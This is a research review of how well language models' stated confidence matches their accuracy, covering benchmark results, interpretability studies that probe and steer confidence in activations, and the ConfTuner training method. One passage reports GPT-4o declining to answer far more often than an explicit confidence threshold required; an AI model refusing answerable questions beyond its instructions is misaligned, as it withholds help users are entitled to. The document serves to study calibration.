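SimpleQA has a milder form of the same problem. Its question writers saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one response was wrong.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because correct answers it gave with high confidence are marked wrong. According to Wikipedia, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong. The benchmark's team partly replicated this result.

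Newer models have much lower calibration errors. The next table combines launch figures with those in a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article. For comparison, the last column gives the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 89% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 84% | 96% |
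| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 88% | 95% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% | 54% |

Calibration error fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but higher accuracy can explain the whole fall. The newer model still did only slightly better than if it had claimed certainty every time. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat that baseline by about 20 points, compared with 8 and 12 for their predecessors in the table, so their stated confidence seems to have become more realistic. Even for them, most of the drop in calibration error matches the rise in accuracy.

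Accuracy has risen further since then. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 61.4%. A model with that accuracy could state 100% confidence on every question and still have a calibration error of 39%, lower than any in the table. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy but stresses that calibration error matters too. The review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed that developers rarely publish calibration errors themselves.

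Phan and colleagues describe high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning confident false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that either can occur without the other. A model that invents every answer has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence, while a model that is always right has the maximum error if it does the same.

### Eleven models on easier and harder questions

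If overconfidence comes partly from testing models on questions they get wrong, it should shrink or reverse on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this with eleven models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They preregistered a set of analyses but made the comparison of difficulty across question sets afterwards.

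Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the answers right. The result depends on the mix of questions, however. If each of the six question sets counts equally, the published tables give 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. The averages for the separate sets, calculated from the same tables, vary much more (differences are calculated before rounding):

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
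|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

On the two easiest sets, the models were underconfident. Average overconfidence was largest on LSAT-AR, but the models split sharply into two groups there. Four models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got at least 95% of the puzzles right. The other seven got 29% to 45% right and stated average confidences of 64% to 90%. The two Llama models were the most confident of the seven, at about 89%, with accuracies of 34% and 38%. All the models attempted the same puzzles, so a question's difficulty depends on the model.

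For HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers instead of having the models generate them, and about half were false. The prompt told the model that it had given the answer itself. Stated confidence averaged 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for o3. The o3 average was close to the share of correct answers, but stating 54% for every answer would have given the same average.

Michael and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the eleven models failed to answer in a usable form. This left only 86 of the 230 LSAT-AR puzzles, so the results for that set are less certain than those for BoolQ, with 2,503 questions.

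### Guessing when people will die

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question asks at what age an American man will die, given that he has lived to at least 25. The model gives a single age and the probability that it is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider range makes the same question easier, and the model can infer this from the question.

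LifeEval also gives a true probability for each guess, calculated from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. Let $q_i(s)$ be the chance that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$p(k,r \mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s) \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} \bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr).$$

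The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, because nobody can predict an individual's death exactly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish this uncertainty, which no amount of knowledge can remove, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which is the kind most factual questions involve.

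The models stated higher confidence for wider ranges, but the increase was too small. They stated 34.2% confidence for the narrowest range, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the widest, when it was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues compared five models marketed for reasoning with six chat models:

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
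| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Percentages that were multiples of five | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The two groups guessed about equally well, so the difference in ECE comes almost entirely from their stated confidence. The fourth row gives the slope of a regression line, which is 0 when confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right and near 1 when confidence hardly falls at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely depended on whether its guess had to be within one year or twenty.

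The reasoning models may have done well partly because they recalled the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for specific table values in the models' reasoning. It found strong evidence of recall in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, compared with 0% for GPT-4o. When answers with any sign of recall were excluded, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. But this left only 35 to 45 answers each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so the comparison depends mainly on two versions of Claude Sonnet. The chat group also includes older and smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference is hard to attribute to reasoning alone.

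### Why confidence changes less than accuracy

Psychologists call the LifeEval pattern the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in 1977 in people, who became more overconfident as tasks got harder and were underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, regression to the mean, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. In their account, difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only as far as the person or model notices it.

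A simple formula shows how this works. Let $a$ be the true chance of being right on a type of question and $\bar a$ its average over the test. Suppose average stated confidence is

$$c = \bar c + b\,(a - \bar a), \qquad 0 \le b < 1.$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the overconfidence:

$$c - a = (\bar c - \bar a) - (1-b)(a - \bar a).$$

If $b$ is below 1, the model is overconfident on harder-than-average questions and underconfident on easier ones, even when its average confidence equals its average accuracy and the first bracket is zero. The model need not be trying to appear confident for this to happen.

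The LifeEval results for the narrowest and widest ranges give $b = (80.5 - 34.2)/(92.0 - 9.6) = 0.56$. On a straight line between those points, confidence equals the true probability at about 66%. Without any general bias, the two would be equal at the average true probability, about 53%. Regression can explain the slope, but the models' confidence was also somewhat too high overall.

Another explanation, from Xiong and colleagues, is that models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. People like round numbers, and the numbers they write down tend to be high. Michael and colleagues also attribute the rounding to imitation. They support this with a small comparison of stated confidence and token probability in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The token probabilities were much finer-grained than the stated numbers, and fewer than 1% of them were multiples of five.

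In that comparison, stated confidence and token probability had similar ECEs, with stated confidence often slightly better. Kim and Kang, however, found token probability better calibrated in small models. Michael and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from their own result, because their models reasoned before answering, which biases the token probability of the final answer. They also had access to only the five most probable tokens from GPT-4o, and assigned zero probability to any answer option not among them.

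The imitation and regression explanations are compatible, and both predict the hard-easy effect. A model that writes "90%" out of habit has a $b$ close to zero. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model, each on text whose speakers use a different number for the same degree of certainty, while leaving the model's factual knowledge unchanged. If imitation sets the level of confidence, the copies should state different percentages on unrelated questions. Regression predicts that the hard-easy effect will shrink when the model gets better information about difficulty, even if its habits of speech stay the same.

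The existing evidence partly supports each explanation. Dai and Wang found multiples of five even on an unusual scale, which looks like habit. On LifeEval, the models that most often recalled the life tables, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the smallest hard-easy slopes (0.053 and 0.092), as regression would predict. Chat training may also contribute. Michael and colleagues suggest that RLHF could teach models to state higher confidence if users prefer confident-sounding answers, but they did not test this.

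### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and the main measure is the Brier score.

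The researchers compare each score with 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25%. Five of the fifteen models did worse than this baseline. It is misleading for a model that gets more than a quarter of the questions right, because a model with 50% accuracy that always states 50% is calibrated but scores 0.25. A fairer baseline is $a(1-a)$, the score a model would get by stating its actual accuracy $a$ for every question. The last column gives this figure for some of the models and for the one person who took the test.

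| Model or person | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
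| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models below the random baseline, but its confidence was more useful than a constant, meaning the same well-chosen percentage for every answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, a constant would have done as well or slightly better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than a constant, although it was one of Google's newest models. Nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

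The human tester gained more from varying confidence than any model in the table. The tester was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups. The better models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they usually stated 25% but guessed right more often than that. They may have stated 25% because the prompt defined 25 as a random guess among four options. The wrong options may also have been less plausible than the researchers intended, which would let a model guess well without knowing the fact.

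### How far the overconfidence extends

On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.6 had an RMS calibration error of 46% at 34% accuracy. That error almost certainly reflects overconfidence, although RMS error doesn't show direction. The same model was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, where it got 76% of the questions right. So "systematic overconfidence" fairly describes how models behave on questions they mostly get wrong, but not how they behave on every test. On SciQ and SAT-EN, even the models of 2024 and 2025 could be underconfident on questions they nearly always got right.

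The evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated is weaker than LifeEval suggests. On SciQ, their average ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.067 for chat models. On SAT-EN and BoolQ, their ECE was only about 0.02 lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE on LifeEval, at 0.025, but its ECE on ConfidenceBench was 0.198. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then stayed about the same, at 0.121, at high effort. Some reasoning seems to help, but adding more does not keep reducing the error.

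The prompt format may explain some of the underconfidence that Michael and colleagues found. For SciQ and SAT-EN, they asked for a probability for every option, summing to 1. Like the multiple-guess prompts of Tian and colleagues, this can lower confidence in the chosen answer. For BoolQ, they asked for a single percentage, and the models were overconfident by about 10 points even though they got 82% of the answers right. No set in the study used both formats, so the results don't separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. LSAT-AR also used the every-option format but had the largest gap of the six sets, so that format alone is not enough to prevent overconfidence on hard questions.

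## What the stated number reflects inside the model

A model that states a percentage might be reporting, accurately or not, an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Or it might write "90%" because people often write "90%" in such places, as Xiong and colleagues suspected from the high, round numbers in their results. ECE and AUROC cannot distinguish these possibilities because they only compare the stated number with the outcome. Several studies from 2026 therefore examined models' internal states, which is possible only with open models. The largest model they examined has 27 billion parameters.

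### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, the activations, for every token. Write this list as a vector $h$. A linear probe predicts some quantity from it with a weighted sum,

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b,$$

where researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. If the probe predicts well on new questions, the activations contain information about that quantity. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

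Like the probe in the GPT-3 study, such a probe cannot show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In steering, they add a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A common choice for $v$ is the average activation in high-confidence examples minus the average in low-confidence ones. Researchers can also copy activations from one run of the model into another (patching) or overwrite them with an average (ablation). Circuit analysis uses such replacements to find which attention heads and MLP blocks produce a behaviour. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP blocks process each token separately.

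### A rating stored next to the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested when a model computes its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model could compute its confidence just before writing it, or compute it while processing the answer and store it for later. A language model's activations at any point in a text depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. If they already contain a confidence rating, the model formed it before the request.

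Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated level, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon of the prompt also changed the level, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect on it.

The researchers also swapped the line break's activations between questions, to test whether they carry only the content of the answer. When a question with a high rating received activations from one with a low rating, stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had less effect. Every swap brought in activations from an unrelated question, so the difference must come from the rating they carried.

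The researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, then blocked some tokens from drawing on others and counted how often the stated confidence changed. Blocking the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed up to 21%. Blocking the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. This order suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

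About four in five ratings stayed the same after each cut, so the line break is unlikely to be the only route. With the original prompt, cutting the direct link from line break to colon had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or more tokens in between carried the same information. The researchers call storage the dominant route, not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering.

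The claim that models compute confidence *while answering* goes slightly further than the experiment supports. Gemma was rereading an answer, after an opening sentence that announced a question and an answer "you previously provided". The researchers argue that rereading an answer produces the same activations as writing it, but that is true only when the preceding text is identical. The results do show that Gemma forms a confidence rating before it is asked for one, because the opening sentence does not mention confidence. It is less certain that Gemma would form one without a cue that the answer will be reviewed.

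The stored rating also reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers take this further 38% as evidence that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, but the rating is no more accurate than token probability. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the length-corrected token probability.

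### An accuracy signal that the number does not follow

If the model stores an assessment, we can ask how closely it matches the model's chance of being right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two probes in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the accuracy probe, they had a model answer each question 50 times and used the share of right answers as the target. They took the activations from a prompt that did not mention confidence. For the confidence probe, they asked the model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, not to solve it.

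In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's reading correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in its target, and the confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in its own. Yet the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model holds a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to use it when it states a percentage, which they call a "readout failure".

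A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it looks. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance between the readings of two probes is

$$\text{Cov}(w_a \cdot h,\; w_c \cdot h) = w_a^{\top}\, \Sigma\, w_c.$$

This can be large even when $w_a$ and $w_c$ are at right angles. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second. The probes then give identical readings even though the cosine between their directions is 0.

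Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variation. Each set explained at most about 6% of the variation in the other quantity. The two signals therefore seem largely separate in this model. This separation may partly follow from the model's behaviour, because if stated confidence hardly tracks accuracy, good probes for the two will have little in common whatever the mechanism. The probes do show that the model has an internal accuracy signal, which its behaviour did not show.

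The relationship also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as a difference between group averages, the cosine rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, so higher confidence pointed away from accuracy. They attribute this to reasoning interfering with the rating, which they call the "reasoning contamination effect". But their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Being asked to solve the problem may matter, but these measurements cannot show an effect of the reasoning itself.

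### Steering the number towards the probe

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. To find a direction for confidence, they asked each question with 11 different instructions, some telling the model to be cautious and others telling it to be bold, and subtracted the model's average activation when it gave low ratings from its average when it gave high ones. Adding this direction to Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, raised average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered confidence to 18%. A direction found on MATH also shifted stated confidence on three other question sets, though only weakly in Qwen. Because the instructions differed between the high and low groups, the direction may partly represent being told to sound cautious.

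The correction has two stages:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the chance of success from activations at the end of the question. A curve fitted on separate questions calibrates this estimate, which becomes the target percentage.
2. A second fitted curve gives the steering strength that produces the target percentage on average. The model then states its confidence with that amount of steering, which differs from question to question.

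On MATH, this greatly reduced the calibration error:

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the gain as four- to sevenfold, which does not match their table. The gain is large by either count, but it mostly reflects the quality of the probe. The second stage trains the model to write the probe's estimate, so a developer with access to the activations could display that estimate directly.

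The scoring compares the average of 50 stated percentages with the share of right answers in 50 separate attempts. It can therefore show whether the steered percentage matches how often the model answers a question correctly, but not whether the percentage is higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. The GPT-3 experiment has the same limit.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

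*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) started from the models' errors and looked for the internal components that raise stated confidence. It studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three question sets: PopQA (short factual questions), NQOpen (questions drawn from Google searches) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions). Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

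A stated number is awkward to trace because many numbers count as confident. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the average logit of six high numbers and that of six low ones, just before the model wrote its rating:

$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c,$$

where $H$ runs from 70 to 99, $L$ runs from 0 to 30, and $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of number $c$. For each wrong answer, they ran the model twice, once with its own answer in the prompt and once with the correct answer in its place. They kept the cases where the replacement sharply lowered $D$ and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference.

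The components that contributed most were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, almost all of them were MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they were MLP blocks and two attention heads. Most of the top ten components were the same on all three question sets, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of question.

Three kinds of intervention supported a causal role. Keeping only 2,000 to 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections reproduced over 70% of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of $D$ on PopQA and NQOpen. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the outputs of single components with their outputs from the run containing the correct answer. Replacing the outputs of several of Llama's early MLP blocks one at a time changed nothing, even though those blocks had ranked highly, so the ranking alone would have overstated their importance.

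Zhao and colleagues then ablated or steered the top ten components on all the questions, including those the model got right. The last column shows Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the model's stated numbers, without changing the model, using an S-shaped curve fitted to labelled answers. They included this comparison in four of the six settings.

| Model | Question set | ECE before | Best ECE after intervention | ECE with Platt scaling |
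|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

Platt scaling had the lower error in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to beat such methods, and present the reductions in error as further evidence that these components cause overconfidence. The reported figures also come from the best of several settings, selected using the same questions used for scoring. In a check on Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced the ECE from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA.

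For Llama on PopQA, ablation gave the lowest ECE, 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. Moderate steering had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. So ablation probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well than moderate steering did, despite its better calibration. The paper reports no AUROC to check this.

A control experiment changes what the circuit appears to represent, because its components respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave and hardly at all to whether it is true. Qwen had answered "architect" to the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", when the correct answer was "politician". Zhao and colleagues also replaced such answers with a different wrong answer of the same type, such as "priest", and with an unrelated phrase, such as "board game". Across the PopQA cases, $D$ fell by 8.5 with the correct answer, 7.7 with the other wrong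 answer and 8.7 with the unrelated phrase. Kim and Kang's supplied-answer test gave a similar result.

This conclusion covers only the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected. In a separate group of wrong answers, substituting the correct answer *raised* confidence, and the same analysis found an entirely different top ten. These small models therefore seem to have some mechanism that moves confidence in the right direction, as well as the one that inflates it.

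### Confidence and the decision not to answer

If a stated percentage helps predict what a model does when nobody asks for one, it is probably more than fluent text. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and recorded two measures of confidence in each answer, the token probability after temperature scaling and the level the model stated on the ten-phrase scale. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option that let the model decline to answer.

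GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to choose an answer. When it also had the option to decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions. Its scaled token probability was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046, and predicted these refusals far better than the question's general difficulty did. At a token confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer.

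Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability in all four models. Yet it improved the prediction of refusals even after the researchers accounted for token probability and difficulty. Token probability also improved predictions beyond what stated confidence provided, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The stated level therefore contains some information about the model's later behaviour that token probability lacks. This is hard to explain if the level is only a habit of speech, although it does not show that the stated level causes the behaviour.

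The causal evidence mentioned in the paper's title concerns token confidence. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma on 500 questions. It declined to answer 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They built the steering direction by contrasting questions that differed in the margin between the best answer's probability and the probability of declining. Steering along that direction should change how often the model declines, whether or not the direction represents confidence in a broader sense. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but they measure those shifts partly by the probability of declining, which is almost the same as the outcome they are explaining.

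In another test, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below an explicit threshold. Higher thresholds produced more refusals, but GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its token confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

Kumaran and colleagues also probed Gemma's activations from just before it answered. The activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of that in scaled token confidence. Adding either measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. The researchers infer that both measures partly reflect one richer internal state. The same activations poorly predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. That figure should be treated with some caution because the paper reports an AUROC of 0.62 for Gemma's token confidence in this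 analysis and 0.81 elsewhere.

### A poor report or a separate habit

The four studies measured different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

| Study | Models examined internally | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | 7, 24 and 27 billion parameters | An answer already given |
| Miao and Ungar | Three families, 7 to 8 billion | A question not yet attempted |
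| Zhao and colleagues | 3 billion, with one check at 7 billion | An answer already given, studied mainly when wrong |
| Kumaran and colleagues | 27 billion | A multiple-choice answer already given |

The DeepMind researchers found that a model can store a rating beside its answer. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that this rating may still be a poor guide to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues examined the last step, where the model turns its internal state into a number. A general tendency to raise the number at that step is compatible with both findings.

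Two experiments that removed the model's answer gave conflicting results. When the DeepMind researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, Gemma 3 27B dropped from high confidence to the lowest level. Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding, but their smaller models stayed confident. The difference could come from the models or from how each team removed the answer, and no study has tried both methods on the same model.

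Miao and Ungar interpret the stated number as a poor report of a good signal, which holds only if the signal is good. They found a good signal for average success on questions of varying difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues found only a weak one for individual answers to obscure factual questions, so even a perfect report of it would have been of limited use. The interpretation also requires the stated number to come from the accuracy signal, which a probe cannot establish. The DeepMind team showed that probes can mislead here, since theirs could decode both correctness and confidence from the token after the line break, where steering had no effect.

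The evidence suggests that, at least in the 27-billion-parameter model, the stated number partly reflects a real assessment of the answer. That assessment seems to concern how plausible the answer looks more than how often such answers are right, and a tendency towards high numbers then inflates the rating. A habit of speech alone would fit the round percentages and the inflation, but it does not fit the link with refusals or the swap experiment, in which activations from another question changed the rating in the expected direction.

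A more direct test would be to steer along the *accuracy* direction and see whether the stated percentage changes. Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction. If the percentage changed only slightly with the accuracy signal, training might strengthen that existing link, but if it did not change at all, training would have to create one.

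## Later supervised training, with percentages and with hedging phrases

Miao and Ungar found information about accuracy inside their models, but the percentages the models stated barely reflected it. Supervised training tries to connect the two by showing a model many answers, each followed by a suitable confidence. Choosing that confidence is difficult because researchers can observe only whether a single answer is right or wrong, a problem that had already arisen in the GPT-3 study.

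### Choosing a target for one answer

Ordinary fine-tuning works badly with the obvious labels, which are "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one. It teaches a model to give each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in the examples. Suppose seven of ten answers are right and the model can't tell which. It learns to give "100%" a probability of 70% and "0%" a probability of 30%. If the software then picks the most probable token, the model writes "100%" all ten times.

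Lin and colleagues worked around this problem by using GPT-3's accuracy on each sub-task as the target for its stated confidence. That works for sums, which a program can generate in groups of similar difficulty, but trivia questions don't come in such groups.

Repeated sampling gives each question its own confidence target. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, for example ten, and use as the target either the share of answers that are right or the share that agree with one another. Only the first measure requires an answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the target is 0% by the first measure and 100% by the second. Both measures are also noisy with only ten samples.

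Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, dispense with targets. They keep the right-or-wrong labels and change the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### The tokenized Brier score

ConfTuner takes four steps for each training question:

1. The model answers the question and writes "Confidence:".
2. The software reads the model's logits for the tokens 0 to $N$ at that point. A softmax over these tokens alone gives each one a probability $q_i$.
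3. It calculates the squared error that each token would earn and averages these errors using the probabilities $q_i$.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this average.

With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. If $\eta$ is the true probability that the answer is right, the expected loss is

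$$\eta(1-\eta) + \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(\frac{i}{N} - \eta\right)^2.$$

The model controls only the sum, which is a weighted average of squared distances. A weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on its smallest member, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the token nearest to $\eta$.

As with the ordinary Brier score, always writing "70%" for an answer with a 70% chance of being right gives an expected loss of 0.21. A model that wrote "50%" half the time and "90%" the other half would also average 70%, but its expected loss would be 0.25. Spreading probability over several tokens always raises the expected loss, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on 0% and 100% labels would reward it.

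Each right answer in training pushes the model's stated confidence towards 100%, and each wrong one pushes it towards 0%. The model learns to say 70% only for a group of answers that it cannot tell apart and of which 70% are right. The proof defines $\eta$ for one question at a time, but if a model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer is either right or wrong, so $\eta$ would be 1 or 0. Useful middle percentages therefore depend on the model being unable to tell some right answers from wrong ones, and a model that memorized its training questions would lose them.

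### ConfTuner's results

Li and colleagues trained three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually take several steps to answer. Training used one answer per question and took four minutes. They compared the result with two earlier methods: SaySelf, which takes its targets from agreement among 100 sampled answers per question, and LACIE, which trains a model on how a simulated listener reacts to its answers. The scores below are averages over new HotpotQA questions and four datasets not used in training (GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA).

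| Model | Measure | Untrained | SaySelf | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.239 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.340 | 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.646 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | ECE | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.368 | 0.188 |
| Ministral 8B | AUROC | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.580 | 0.681 |

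ConfTuner has the best average in every row, but not on every question set. Qwen's ECE on GSM8K was 0.131 before training and 0.130 after, and both rival methods did slightly better. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.515, close to chance.

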